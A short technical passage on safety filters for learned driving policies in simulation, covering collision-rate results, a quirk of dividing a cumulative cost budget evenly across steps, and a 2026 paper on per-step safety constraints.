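In four simulated driving tasks, this filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The filtered cars kept smaller minimum distances in all four tasks, so they did not avoid collisions simply by staying farther away from everything. The baseline was an ordinary learned policy without a safety filter, so the comparison does not show whether the filter is better than training with a constraint.

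Dividing the budget evenly can also have odd effects when costs come in whole units. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first limit is about 0.1, so the filter rejects any action that costs 1. If the policy incurs no cost, the limit rises as the steps run out and reaches 1 about ten steps before the end. The basic rule, without the adjustment for traffic, would then allow an action that costs 1 at almost every remaining step. The rule keeps the total cost within budget, but near the end it allows actions it rejected earlier, even if they are equally dangerous.

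A fixed limit on each action avoids this, and normally leaves most of any cumulative budget unused. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) presents a method that aims to satisfy a safety condition at every step, and its final costs were close to zero. The authors link this to the per-step objective, in contrast to the expected-cost budgets of two methods they compared it with. Moving such a policy closer to a cumulative budget would mean breaking the per-step limit, even though the unused allowance may seem wasteful.
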